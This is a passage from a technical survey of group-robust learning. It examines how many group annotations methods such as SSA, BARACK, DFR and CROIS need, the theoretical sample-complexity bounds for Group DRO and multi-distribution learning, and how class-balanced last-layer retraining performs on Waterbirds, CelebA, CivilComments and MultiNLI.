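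The predictor's error rate alone does not determine how much its errors reduce the final model's worst-group accuracy. On U-CIFAR10, withholding the class lowered the predictor's accuracy on its worst group by only one to five points, but the final model's worst-group accuracy fell by eight to eleven. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, a 2021 paper on the related problem of fairness between groups, warns that training can spread errors in predicted labels.

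The method in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* therefore considers the predictor's confidence when it assigns groups, whereas SSA's final labels include even its least confident predictions.

*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes a method that trains on partly annotated data without predicting the missing groups. The method's accuracy on the minority group rose with the share of annotated examples and then levelled off, while ordinary Group DRO kept improving until it matched the accuracy reached with full annotation. Sohoni and colleagues consider the paper's method substantially less accurate than predicting the groups.

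### Comparison with retraining the last layer

SSA and DFR can use the same annotations, those of the validation set. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares published results and adds its own method, GSR. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with 16 groups for CivilComments.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
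|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 | 81.3 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

DFR is clearly ahead of SSA on Waterbirds and clearly behind it on MultiNLI, and their other differences are within the noise. At smaller budgets, SSA is best compared with CROIS, which Nguyen and colleagues tested on the same shares of the same validation sets. CROIS was less than a point ahead of SSA on both image datasets with 5 per cent of the annotations, but SSA was ahead on both with 10 per cent, so neither method is consistently better with the same number of annotations.

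They differ much more in computing time. On a single graphics processor, training SSA's three predictors and running its Group DRO stage took about 11 hours on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA, while refitting a last layer takes minutes.

GSR combines parts of both approaches. It retrains only the last layer, but on an unannotated tenth of the training set that the network has not yet seen. It uses half of the group-annotated examples to estimate how giving each unannotated example more weight would change the loss on each group. It then adjusts those weights, refits the layer and repeats the process 50 to 100 times. It uses the other half of the annotated examples to choose the best version. Qiao and colleagues used whole validation sets, so their results do not show how well GSR works with a few dozen annotations.

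Methods that end with Group DRO are also vulnerable to wrong class labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped 10 per cent of the training class labels at random. Even with every group annotation, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6 to 72.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 89.3 to 66.9 per cent on CelebA. Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss, so Group DRO may put more weight on groups that contain many errors. Jo and colleagues expect SSA to have the same problem, but they did not test it.

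The paper's own method, POTER, gives more weight to training examples whose features resemble those of annotated minority examples from the same class, rather than predicting groups. With the same label errors, it scored 89.4 per cent on Waterbirds and 87.6 per cent on CelebA. But it needs correct class labels in the annotated set.

### Group labels from vision-language models

A model already trained to measure how well a text matches an image may be able to label groups without any annotated examples. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, one such model. For Waterbirds, they compared each image with descriptions of a bird in a forest and a bird on water, and took the better match as the background label. They then kept CLIP's networks fixed and learned a text prompt for each class, with more weight on small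 groups and groups that the model often misclassified.

The table shows their results in per cent for the larger of two CLIP models. MetaShift is a dataset of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's accuracy in labelling the attribute, worst group | 72.0 | 97.1 | 85.3 |
| Final worst-group accuracy with CLIP's labels | 86.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
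| Final worst-group accuracy with true labels | 87.1 | 88.3 | 92.3 |

CLIP's labels worked about as well as the true ones, even on Waterbirds, where they were wrong for 28 per cent of one group. Jiang and colleagues replaced the validation labels too, so tuning required no human annotations. The final Waterbirds score is more than six points below the 92.9 per cent that DFR reached with a different network and 1,199 annotations.

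Whether CLIP can replace a small annotated set depends on the attribute. On Waterbirds, SSA's predictor needed only about 60 annotated images to label at least 85 per cent of every group correctly, a better result than CLIP's. On CelebA, CLIP recognised gender far better than SSA's predictor did with 993 annotations. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models may do better on backgrounds.

Someone still has to know what the spurious attribute is and describe it in words, and the model has to be able to recognise it. Jiang and colleagues therefore see their method as most useful for known problems, such as social biases, or where experts can say what to look for. Naming the attribute helps a great deal. When they instead grouped Waterbirds images by clustering their features, the labels were right for only 17.9 per cent of the worst group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,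 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also found that automatic group labels became much less accurate as the spurious attribute became more complex. *ViG-Bias* (2024) tries to automate the naming too, by extracting keywords for possible spurious attributes. It then uses the keywords to sort images into groups and runs Group DRO.

People may still have to annotate examples for tuning. The method in *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024), for example, relies on a validation set with group labels when the attribute is known. A team would also need some annotated examples to tell whether its model's labels are closer to 97 or 72 per cent correct.

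People can limit that work by checking only the doubtful cases. In *ACT as Human* (2025), one multimodal model labels the data, another model flags likely errors, and people review the most suspicious examples. This cut human annotation costs by up to 90 per cent, and on most datasets the trained models came within two points of models trained on fully human-annotated data. The experiments used ordinary labels, though, and the saving could be smaller for group labels, because a model that confidently mistakes minority examples for majority ones would not flag them for review.

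## How does the required number grow with the rarity and the number of groups?

If people annotate examples at random, the number they need is inversely proportional to the rarest group's share of the data, so a group half as common takes twice as many annotations. Searching only within the rarest group's class can reduce this number several-fold. The effect of the number of groups is less certain. In theory, extra groups add few annotations if people can choose which group the next example comes from, but in practice they usually learn an example's group only by annotating it.

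### The cost of finding rare examples

If a method needs $k$ examples from a group that makes up a share $q$ of the data, finding them by annotating random examples takes $k/q$ annotations on average. Blond men make up 0.92 per cent of the CelebA validation set, so finding 20 of them takes about 2,200 annotations.

Class labels reduce the number of annotations needed to find a rare group. In CelebA, men make up 6 per cent of the people labelled blond, so finding 20 blond men takes only about 340 annotations if people look at just those photographs. In general, if the group makes up a share $q$ of the data and its class a share $c$, finding $k$ examples takes $ck/q$ annotations instead of $k/q$. The reduction is large on CelebA because only 15 per cent of the photographs show blond people.

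Searching class by class saves fewer annotations on Waterbirds, because both classes contain a minority group. Finding 32 waterbirds on land in the training set takes about 2,700 random annotations, which would also include more than enough landbirds on water. Searching class by class takes about 640 annotations for each minority group, or about 1,300 in total.

Sohoni and colleagues did not count the annotations needed to find rare examples when they tested BARACK on CelebA with 64 training and 64 validation examples per group. Finding 64 blond men in the training set would take about 7,500 annotations of randomly chosen photographs, or 1,100 if only photographs of blond people were annotated. Collecting all 512 photographs in the experiment, including the validation examples, would take about 14,500 annotations with random sampling, or 2,500 if class labels were used to choose which photographs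 to annotate.

These figures are averages, so a team that stops after $k/q$ annotations has only about an even chance of finding $k$ examples. To be 95 per cent sure of finding 20 blond men in the CelebA validation set, it would need about 3,000 random annotations rather than 2,200.

A small random sample may contain no rare examples at all. The probability that $m$ random annotations all miss the group is

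$$(1-q)^m\approx e^{-qm}$$

A random sample of 60 images from the Waterbirds training set has a 49 per cent chance of containing no waterbirds on land. The 60-image samples in the earlier experiments contained six or seven of them because they came from the more balanced validation set. On CelebA, 100 random training photographs have a 43 per cent chance of including no blond man. If a group makes up a fraction $q$ of the data, it takes about $3/q$ annotations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one member, or about 350 for blond men on CelebA.

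### Upper bounds for Group DRO and predicted groups

The product $qm$ is the number of examples from the rarest group that $m$ random annotations contain on average. It also appears in a theoretical guarantee for Group DRO. Sohoni and colleagues studied the excess worst-group loss, which is the difference between a trained model's worst-group loss on new data and the lowest that any model of the same kind could reach. They proved that if Group DRO trains only on the $m$ annotated examples, this excess is very likely to be at most of order

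$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{qm}}$$

"Of order" means the formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the bound scales but not its value. The square root comes from sampling error. The average loss over $N$ random examples typically differs from the true average by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the rarest group has the fewest examples. Halving the bound takes four times as many annotations. If the rarest group becomes ten times rarer, keeping the bound the same takes ten times as many.

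Standard training has no such guarantee, even with unlimited data. Sohoni and colleagues constructed a case in which every input looks the same and each class is its own group. Standard training then assigns each class a probability equal to its overall frequency, which gives the rarest class a very high loss. If there are two classes and one makes up 1 per cent of the data, the worst-group loss is 6.6 times the lowest achievable.

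BARACK's guarantee also depends on how well it predicts the missing groups. Let $n$ be the total number of training examples and $r$ the highest error rate of the group predictor on any true group. The excess worst-group loss is then at most of order

$$\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}$$

The term $1/\sqrt{qn}$ is the bound for Group DRO with every training example annotated. The term $r/q$ accounts for wrong group predictions. Here $r$ is divided by $q$ because even a low error rate in a large group can misplace many examples relative to the size of a small group. If a minority group makes up 1 per cent of the data and the predictor wrongly places 1 per cent of everyone else in it, about half of the predicted group does not belong there.

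The predictor itself learns from the $m$ annotated examples, so $r$ should fall as $m$ grows. Sohoni and colleagues assumed that a perfect group predictor exists and trained theirs with Group DRO, which gives an error rate of at most order $1/\sqrt{q_g m}$ on a group with share $q_g$. Larger groups therefore have lower error rates, which partly offsets the larger number of examples they can contribute to the wrong group. The resulting bound for BARACK is of order

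$$\frac{1}{q\sqrt{m}}$$

This bound is weaker than the one for running Group DRO on the $m$ annotated examples alone, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{q}$, or about 11 on CelebA. For its bound to match, BARACK would need $1/q$ times as many annotations, which is 117 times as many on CelebA.

In the experiments, however, BARACK had the higher worst-group accuracy in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget that Sohoni and colleagues tested.

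One reason is that BARACK's bound has to hold even when prediction errors fall on the most damaging examples. Real errors seem to be closer to random, as the experiment with flipped labels suggested. If errors are fully random within each true group, BARACK is also guaranteed to do about as well as standard training, however inaccurate its predictions. The worst-case bound is also uninformative at realistic error rates. With 32 annotated training examples per group on CelebA, the predictor was right for 85.9 per cent of the group it handled worst, so $r$ is about 0.14 and $r/q$ is about 16. The bound gives no useful guarantee when $r/q$ is near 1 or above.

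The omitted constants matter too. The bound for Group DRO on the annotated examples has a better rate, but the rate does not reflect how hard it is to train a large network on 32 images. BARACK's final model instead learns the task from the whole training set.

Unannotated data can also improve the theoretical bound. If the predictor learns from both annotated and unannotated examples, the bound can fall to order

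$$\frac{1}{q\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{qm}$$

The part that depends on annotations now halves when $m$ doubles, rather than only when $m$ quadruples. This requires strong assumptions, including that a perfect group predictor exists and that its predictions hardly change when an image is slightly altered.

### Can majority examples replace minority ones?

Upper bounds leave open the possibility that a better method could overcome a shortage of minority examples. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) proves lower bounds that hold for every method. It studies a simple problem with two classes, where each input is a number between 0 and 1 and the method knows whether each training example belongs to the majority or minority group. The test data contain equal shares of both groups. The only other assumption is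 that the relevant probabilities change gradually with the input.

In one version of the problem, the two groups are simply a common class and a rare one. With $n_{\min}$ minority examples, every method has an excess error of at least

$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

on the hardest problems of this kind. The number of majority examples does not appear in the formula. To classify an input, a method has to know which class is more common there, and even perfect knowledge of one class leaves the other uncertain.

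In the other version, the groups tend to have different inputs but share the same relation between input and class. Majority examples can then help if the inputs overlap. Let $n_{\mathrm{maj}}$ be the number of majority examples and $\tau$ the overlap, which is 0 when the groups share no inputs and 1 when their inputs have the same distribution. The lower bound is

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau)+n_{\mathrm{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}$$

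With 100 minority examples, 10,000 majority examples and no overlap, the expression in the large brackets is 200. With an overlap of 10 per cent it is 1,190, which gives the same bound as about 600 minority examples without overlap.

A simple method matches these limits, up to a constant factor, when the groups are the classes or have little overlap. It discards majority examples until the groups are equal in size, divides the inputs into small intervals and predicts the more common class in each. In the worst case, therefore, the discarded examples would have helped little. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many minority examples, but that rate is specific to problems with one input and no further structure.

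Chatterji and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks. They trained on 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, setting aside a fifth for validation, and measured accuracy on equal numbers of both. Adding more dogs raised accuracy by about six points, while adding more cats made little difference and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio was less than two points better than adding only the dogs. This is weaker evidence about spurious attributes because the rare group was a whole class.

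When the attribute is spurious, majority examples can also reveal more about the minority groups than the theory assumes. A waterbird has much the same shape on land as on water, so a network can learn the core feature from majority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues' network did so from a training set with no minority groups. The lower bounds therefore rule out a general guarantee from a few dozen minority examples, but they don't rule out good results on particular datasets. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that a method has to exploit some structure in the data to beat discarding majority examples.

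### Last-layer retraining with Gaussian features

Fixed features are one such structure, and they make the problem easier to analyse. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2024) models the features of each of four groups as a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud of points. The clouds have the same shape but different centres. The classes are equally common, and each contains a minority group of the same size.

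They compared two forms of group balancing: discarding examples from common groups, as DFR does, and giving examples from rare groups more weight. With unlimited data, both lead to the same classifier for any distribution, since each gives every group a quarter of the total weight. In the Gaussian model, this classifier has a lower worst-group error than one fitted without balancing if the direction that separates the classes is unrelated to the one that separates the values of the spurious attribute.

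With limited data, the methods may differ. Let $p$ be the number of features, $n$ the number of retraining examples and $n_{\min}$ the number in each minority group. Welfert and colleagues measured the squared distance between the fitted weights and those that unlimited data would give. Their bound on this distance is of order

$$\frac{p}{n}\ \text{for weighting},\qquad \frac{p}{n_{\min}}\ \text{for discarding}$$

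For a fixed minority share, $n_{\min}$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the rates for weighting and discarding differ only by a constant. The formula for weighting leaves out constants, so comparing the rates can't show that weighting has a large advantage when the minority groups are rare. In the simulations, both methods approached their ideal weights at a similar speed. Discarding had a higher worst-group error only when the sample was very small.

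In the simulations, the number of rare examples also seemed to matter more than their share. With 10,000 examples, balancing kept the worst-group error low even when the minority groups were very rare. The simulated data had only two features, so a few dozen rare examples could help a lot. On Waterbirds, DFR fits 2,048 features with 133 examples per group, so $p/n_{\min}$ is about 15, far too large for a useful guarantee. The theory for limited data also leaves out DFR's penalty on large weights.

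On real data, Welfert and colleagues retrained the last layer on each validation set with such a penalty. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7 per cent with discarding of majority examples, 78.3 with weighting and 43.3 without balancing. On Waterbirds it was 90.1, 90.0 and 85.5 respectively. On a dataset of coloured digits, weighting did slightly better than discarding, at 94.6 per cent against 93.0. Keeping the extra majority examples therefore had no consistent benefit across the three datasets.

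### The number of groups

Adding groups usually makes the rarest one rarer. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. If two unrelated attributes each point to the wrong class in 5 per cent of a class's examples, both do so in only 0.25 per cent of them. Finding 20 such examples takes 8,000 random annotations within the class.

Learning itself can also take more examples when there are more groups. Multi-distribution learning studies this increase by treating each group as a separate source of data and seeking a classifier whose worst-group error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. The number of examples needed depends on the number of groups $G$ and on a measure $d$ of how flexible the classifiers are. For a finite collection of classifiers, $d$ is the logarithm of their number. Otherwise it is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the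 classifiers can label in every possible way, which is 2,049 for a linear last layer with 2,048 features.

The table shows how the required number grows, leaving out constants and logarithms. The rate for random examples comes from a comparison in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2023) and applies to finite collections of classifiers.

| How the examples arrive | Order of the number needed |
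|---|---|
| At random from the whole population, with a smallest group of share $q$ | $d/(q\varepsilon^2)$ |
| A fixed, equal number from each group | $dG/\varepsilon^2$ |
| From groups chosen during training | $(d+G)/\varepsilon^2$ |

With a fixed number of annotations per group, the total required scales with the product of the model's flexibility $d$ and the number of groups $G$, but adaptive sampling reduces this to their sum. For the linear layer above, going from 4 groups to 64 makes $dG$ sixteen times larger but raises $d+G$ by only 3 per cent.

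*Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) introduced this line of work for several parties who want to learn the same concept. It showed that the total number of examples needed can grow with the logarithm of the number of parties, or with the square of that logarithm, instead of with the number itself. *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) extended this result to problems where no classifier is perfect on every group.

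Their algorithm treats learning as a game between two players. One chooses among the classifiers, and the other puts more weight on the groups where the current choice does badly. At each step, the algorithm draws one example from a group picked according to these weights and uses it to compare all the classifiers. Updating the group weights requires one example from each of the $G$ groups, but the algorithm can reuse that batch for $G$ steps, so each step uses about two examples on average, however many groups there are.

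This settled the question for finite collections of classifiers. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) posed the general case as an open problem. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) solved it with an algorithm that needs about $(d+G)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) gave nearly the same result at about the same time.

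The number can be lower when some classifier has very low error on every group. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) reports that the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, run with different settings, needs only about $(d+G)(\varepsilon+\nu)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $\nu$ is the lowest achievable worst-group error. When $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ are both 0.05, this is a tenth of the earlier figure.

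These formulas describe how the required number of annotations grows, but they don't predict how many are needed in practice. For a linear last layer, four groups and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the value of $(d+G)/\varepsilon^2$ is about 205,000, while DFR works on Waterbirds with balanced subsets of 532 images. The theory must cover the hardest possible data, and a trained network's features are much easier to work with.

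The saving can also depend on the form of the final classifier. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues picks at random among several classifiers for each prediction. They proved that requiring a single fixed classifier from the original collection can raise the required number of samples back to $dG/\varepsilon^2$. This restriction may matter less for last-layer retraining. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also proved an additive bound for a single model when the loss is convex, and so has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. Logistic regression on fixed features has such a loss, but the guarantee then applies to the loss, not the error rate.

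### How many rounds of annotation?

An algorithm that chooses a new group after every example would be awkward with human annotators, who work best in batches. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, asked how many rounds the saving requires. When a perfect classifier exists, the number of examples is of order $dG/\varepsilon$ with one round and $(d+G)/\varepsilon$ with about $\log G$ rounds. Three rounds reduce it to about $(d\sqrt{G}+G)/\varepsilon$, so with 64 groups the multiplier on $d$ falls from 64 to 8.

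Their main algorithm starts with equal weight on every group, fits a classifier and tests it on each group. Groups with too many errors get more weight in the next round, and the final prediction is a majority vote among the classifiers from all rounds.

Several rounds help because some groups need far more examples than others, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Suppose one group needs about $d$ examples, around $\sqrt{G}$ groups need $d/\sqrt{G}$ each, and the rest need $d/G$ each. With three rounds, a learner can take a small sample from every group, then a larger one from the groups it has not yet learned, and then the largest from the one group that remains, for a total of order $d$. With two rounds, it has to skip one of these steps and take more examples than it needs from many groups, which raises the total to about $d\sqrt{G}$.

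When no perfect classifier exists, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao can guarantee the full saving with about $\sqrt{G}$ rounds. On a benchmark with four groups, there is little to gain because the saving in $d$ is at most a factor of four.

### Groups that only annotation reveals

All the adaptive results assume that the learner can request an example from a particular group. This is realistic when groups correspond to hospitals or languages, or when a word search can find them, as with the negations in MultiNLI. But if the group is blond men in a set of unannotated photographs, the learner must annotate about $1/q$ photographs to find each example, where $q$ is the group's share, so the required number of annotations again grows as $1/q$. The annotations of other groups collected along the way are useful only if the method needs them.

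Rittler and Chaudhuri's algorithm selects individual examples for class labeling, but it requires the groups to be known already. In the annotation problem here, the class labels are usually known and the groups have to be annotated.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao tested a version of their method on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, but simulated the requests by resampling fully annotated training sets. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy was 86.4 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with 76.9 for Group DRO, and 88.9 per cent on CelebA, compared with 41.7. On MultiNLI with early stopping, it reached only 43.1 per cent, compared with 77.7 for Group DRO. These experiments compare ways of training on existing annotations, so they do not show that a team could collect fewer.

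Sohoni and colleagues' experiments also don't isolate the effect of the number of groups. BARACK came within three points of full annotation with 256 annotated images on Waterbirds, which has four groups, and with 640 on U-CIFAR10, which has ten. These results are consistent with the required number of annotations growing in proportion to the number of groups, but the two tasks also differ in their images, in the rarity of the smallest group and in whether there is a spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues' run with 64 groups on CelebA used a group label for every training example, so it doesn't show how the number of annotations should grow with the number of groups.

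Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, studied a situation closer to real annotation. A team can choose among several sources of data with known prices and known shares of each group, but learns which group an example belongs to only after paying for it. They measure the value of a sample by its effective size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\sum_g t_g^2/p_g}$$

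Here $n$ is the number of examples collected, $p_g$ is the expected share of group $g$ among them, and $t_g$ is the group's share of the population of interest. The effective size equals $n$ when the shares match and falls sharply when an important group is rare in the sample.

In their example, a team has $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index in a state where 25 per cent of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80 per cent of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and its patients have the same mix as the state. Spending the whole budget at the urban clinic buys 1,000 measurements with an effective size of about 346, while spending it at the rural clinic buys 500 with an effective size of 500. The best plan takes 152 measurements from the urban clinic and 424 from the rural one, for an effective size of about 529. The team then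 has to average active and inactive adults separately and weight the two averages by the state's proportions.

The same formula measures how much class labels help on CelebA. Here, photographs of blond and non-blond people are two sources with the same price, and all four groups are equally important. A random sample of 1,000 training photographs has an effective size of about 124, because it contains only eight or nine blond men. The best split of 1,000 annotations is 683 photographs of blond people and 317 of the others, which raises the expected number of blond men to 39 and the effective size to about 402.

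Harding and colleagues proved that maximising the effective size is the best plan for estimating averages, such as a model's accuracy on each group. For training a classifier, their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about four when there are four equally important groups, so the plan is reasonable but may not be the best. It also requires knowing the group shares, which a team would first have to estimate from a small random sample. Small mistakes in these estimates do little harm, since a relative error of 1 per cent in the shares raises the expected squared error by at most about 6 per cent.

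## How much of the improvement needs group annotations at all?

Part of the improvement from retraining the last layer comes from balancing the classes, which needs no group annotations. In experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, group balancing scored 13 points higher than class balancing on CelebA and six points higher on MultiNLI, but only about one point higher on CivilComments. The two methods scored the same on Waterbirds, where the validation set already has balanced backgrounds.

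### Class-balanced last-layer retraining

LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of each validation set in three ways: sampling examples without balancing, sampling each class equally often, and sampling each group equally often. They kept the training procedure the same, so the difference between the class-balanced and group-balanced results measures what group annotations add. The class-balanced version needed no group annotations for tuning either, because they fixed all its settings in advance.

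The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the smallest group's share of the sampled data in brackets. The shares follow from the group sizes in the validation sets.

| Dataset | No balancing | Class balancing | Group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.0 (11.1) | 92.6 (25.0) | 92.4 (25.0) |
| CelebA | 41.9 (0.9) | 73.7 (3.0) | 87.0 (25.0) |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 57.6 (4.7) | 80.4 (18.6) | 81.8 (25.0) |
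| MultiNLI | 64.6 (0.7) | 64.7 (0.7) | 70.8 (16.7) |

The shares explain most of the pattern. With $K$ classes, class balancing gives a group $g$ in class $y$ the share

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{n_g}{n_y}$$

where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $n_y$ the size of its class. Class balancing therefore corrects a group's rarity only to the extent that its whole class is rare.

On CivilComments, only 11 per cent of comments are toxic, but within each class, fairly similar numbers of comments do and don't mention an identity. Balancing the classes therefore leaves each group with between 19 and 31 per cent of the data, which is close to group balance. On CelebA, class balancing triples the share of blond men, but blond women still outnumber them 16 to one. Accuracy still rises by 32 points, probably because the rarity of blond hair was causing the network to misclassify many blond men. Gaining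 the remaining 13 points requires some way to distinguish the men from the women. On MultiNLI, class balancing changes nothing because the three classes are already equal in size.

The Waterbirds result provides little evidence about the value of annotations. Backgrounds were already balanced within each class, so class balancing and group balancing draw from the same mixture. If the data had the same proportions as the training set, waterbirds on land would make up 2.5 per cent of the total after class balancing.

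LaBonte and colleagues report that class-balanced retraining achieves 94 per cent of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, but the shortfall on CelebA is large. Class balancing and group balancing reduce average accuracy by about the same amount. On CivilComments, it fell from 92.0 per cent to 87.1 with class balancing and 87.5 with group balancing.

A team could also add the held-out examples to the training set and train the whole network on the combined data, again with balanced classes. This scored 81.9 per cent on Waterbirds, 67.2 on CelebA, 61.4 on CivilComments and 69.2 on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI it beat class-balanced retraining by 4.5 points and came within 1.6 points of group-balanced retraining, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. Group DRO makes better use of annotations on MultiNLI, where it reaches 77 to 78 per cent.

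A team can apply class balancing to a network it has already trained, by using it only when retraining the last layer. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, class-balanced retraining scored 73.7 per cent on CelebA and 80.4 per cent on CivilComments when the original network was also trained with class balancing, and 71.1 and 78.4 per cent when it was trained without it.

### Varying the number of rare examples

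To see how much the rarest examples contribute, LaBonte and colleagues varied their number while keeping the size and class balance of the retraining set fixed. On CelebA they started with 92 photographs from each group, then replaced some of the blond men with blond women. When they kept a quarter of the blond men, the set had 23 blond men, 161 blond women and 92 people in each non-blond group. They did the same with both minority groups on Waterbirds, the toxic comments that mention an identity on CivilComments, and the entailed and neutral pairs with a negation on MultiNLI.

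| Rare examples kept | Blond men (CelebA) | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no retraining | – | 44.1 | 72.4 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
| 2.5% | about 2 | 61.1 | 53.5 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 12.5% | about 12 | 72.0 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
| 25% | 23 | 78.2 | 73.6 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 46 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 100% | 92 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 76.1 | 68.3 |

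On CelebA, class balancing with almost no images of blond men raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. The first 23 images of blond men added about 17 more points, and the next 69 added about 10. On CivilComments, nearly all of the gain came from class balancing, and the rare examples added less than a point.

On Waterbirds, however, retraining with few or no minority images did much worse than leaving the network alone, because the last layer was fitted to images whose background nearly always matched the bird. Including a quarter of the minority images, about eight per group, only brought accuracy back to the level of standard training.

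LaBonte and colleagues express these results as percentages of the total gain over standard training, which can mislead. On MultiNLI the total gain is 0.9 points, while the standard deviation between runs is about two points. The first quarter of the rare examples accounts for 44 per cent of that gain, or 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from chance. LaBonte and colleagues write that the first quarter provides 67 per cent of the gain on average over the four datasets, but the percentages in their detailed results are 7, 76, 95 and 44, which average 56. Even the corrected average weights MultiNLI and CelebA equally, although the total gain is 0.9 points on MultiNLI and 45 on CelebA.

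The experiment also understates what a few annotated examples can do. The 23 blond men were mixed with seven times as many blond women, and last-layer training weighted every blond person equally. Someone who knew the groups could discard most of the women or give the men more weight. CROIS used group annotations in this way and reached 87.8 per cent on Waterbirds with only seven waterbirds on land.

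### Holding out 5 per cent of the training data

Most teams have no separate held-out set, so LaBonte and colleagues also tested whether creating one helps. They trained a network on a random 95 per cent of the training set, then retrained its last layer on the other 5 per cent. For comparison, they trained a network on the whole training set. Both procedures used class balancing throughout, and neither used group annotations, even for tuning.

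| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training on all the data | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| Last layer retrained on a held-out 5% | 72.4 | 74.1 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

They called the result a "free lunch" because accuracy rose by eight points on CelebA and 20 on CivilComments with no additional data or annotations. Accuracy fell by three points on MultiNLI, where they suspect the network needed all the data for its first training.

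The paper's text also claims an improvement on Waterbirds, but these figures show none. Another table reports the best of four splits, with 77.4 per cent for Waterbirds, but its figures for CelebA and CivilComments are lower than those for the 5 per cent split, so the two sets of results do not agree. A lack of improvement on Waterbirds would be unsurprising, because 5 per cent of its training set is 240 images, about three of which show waterbirds on land.

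The gains on CelebA and CivilComments were puzzling because the two parts of the data were equally skewed. Retraining on examples the network had already seen scored 66.9 per cent on CelebA and 61.9 per cent on CivilComments, about the same as no retraining. LaBonte and colleagues left the cause of the gains an open question.

### Why class-balanced retraining helps

Hill and colleagues first suspected a combination of two effects. One was neural collapse, which they measured with

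$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ describes how the features vary within classes, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ describes how the class averages differ, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the inverse of a matrix that has none. The value approaches zero if the features collapse. It did not, and on all four benchmarks its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

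The second suspected effect was the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach particular solutions that the training objective doesn't explicitly favor. In logistic regression on separable classes, gradient descent slowly approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. If this explained the improvement, groups whose nearest examples lay further from the boundary should have had higher test accuracy. The correlations between this distance and test accuracy were weak, between −0.14 and 0.53. The retrained layer was also still far from the predicted boundary after ten times the usual number of training steps.

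The improvement from retraining the last layer seemed to come from group balance, since retraining tended to help only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. On CivilComments, a network with only its last layer retrained scored about the same as one trained in full with the same group proportions.

This explanation still has to account for the 5 per cent experiment, where both parts had the same proportions. The answer seems to lie in how the first network balanced its classes. There are three common ways to do it:

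- **Subsetting** discards examples from the larger class.
- **Upsampling** draws examples from the smaller class more often.
- **Upweighting** multiplies the loss on the smaller class.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reported that upsampling and upweighting, which have the same effect on average, could make worst-group accuracy collapse as training went on with standard settings. Hill and colleagues report this collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Subsetting avoids it but can discard rare examples. On Waterbirds, it would cut the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. The 2024 paper proposes mixture balancing, which combines subsetting with resampling and can score higher than either.

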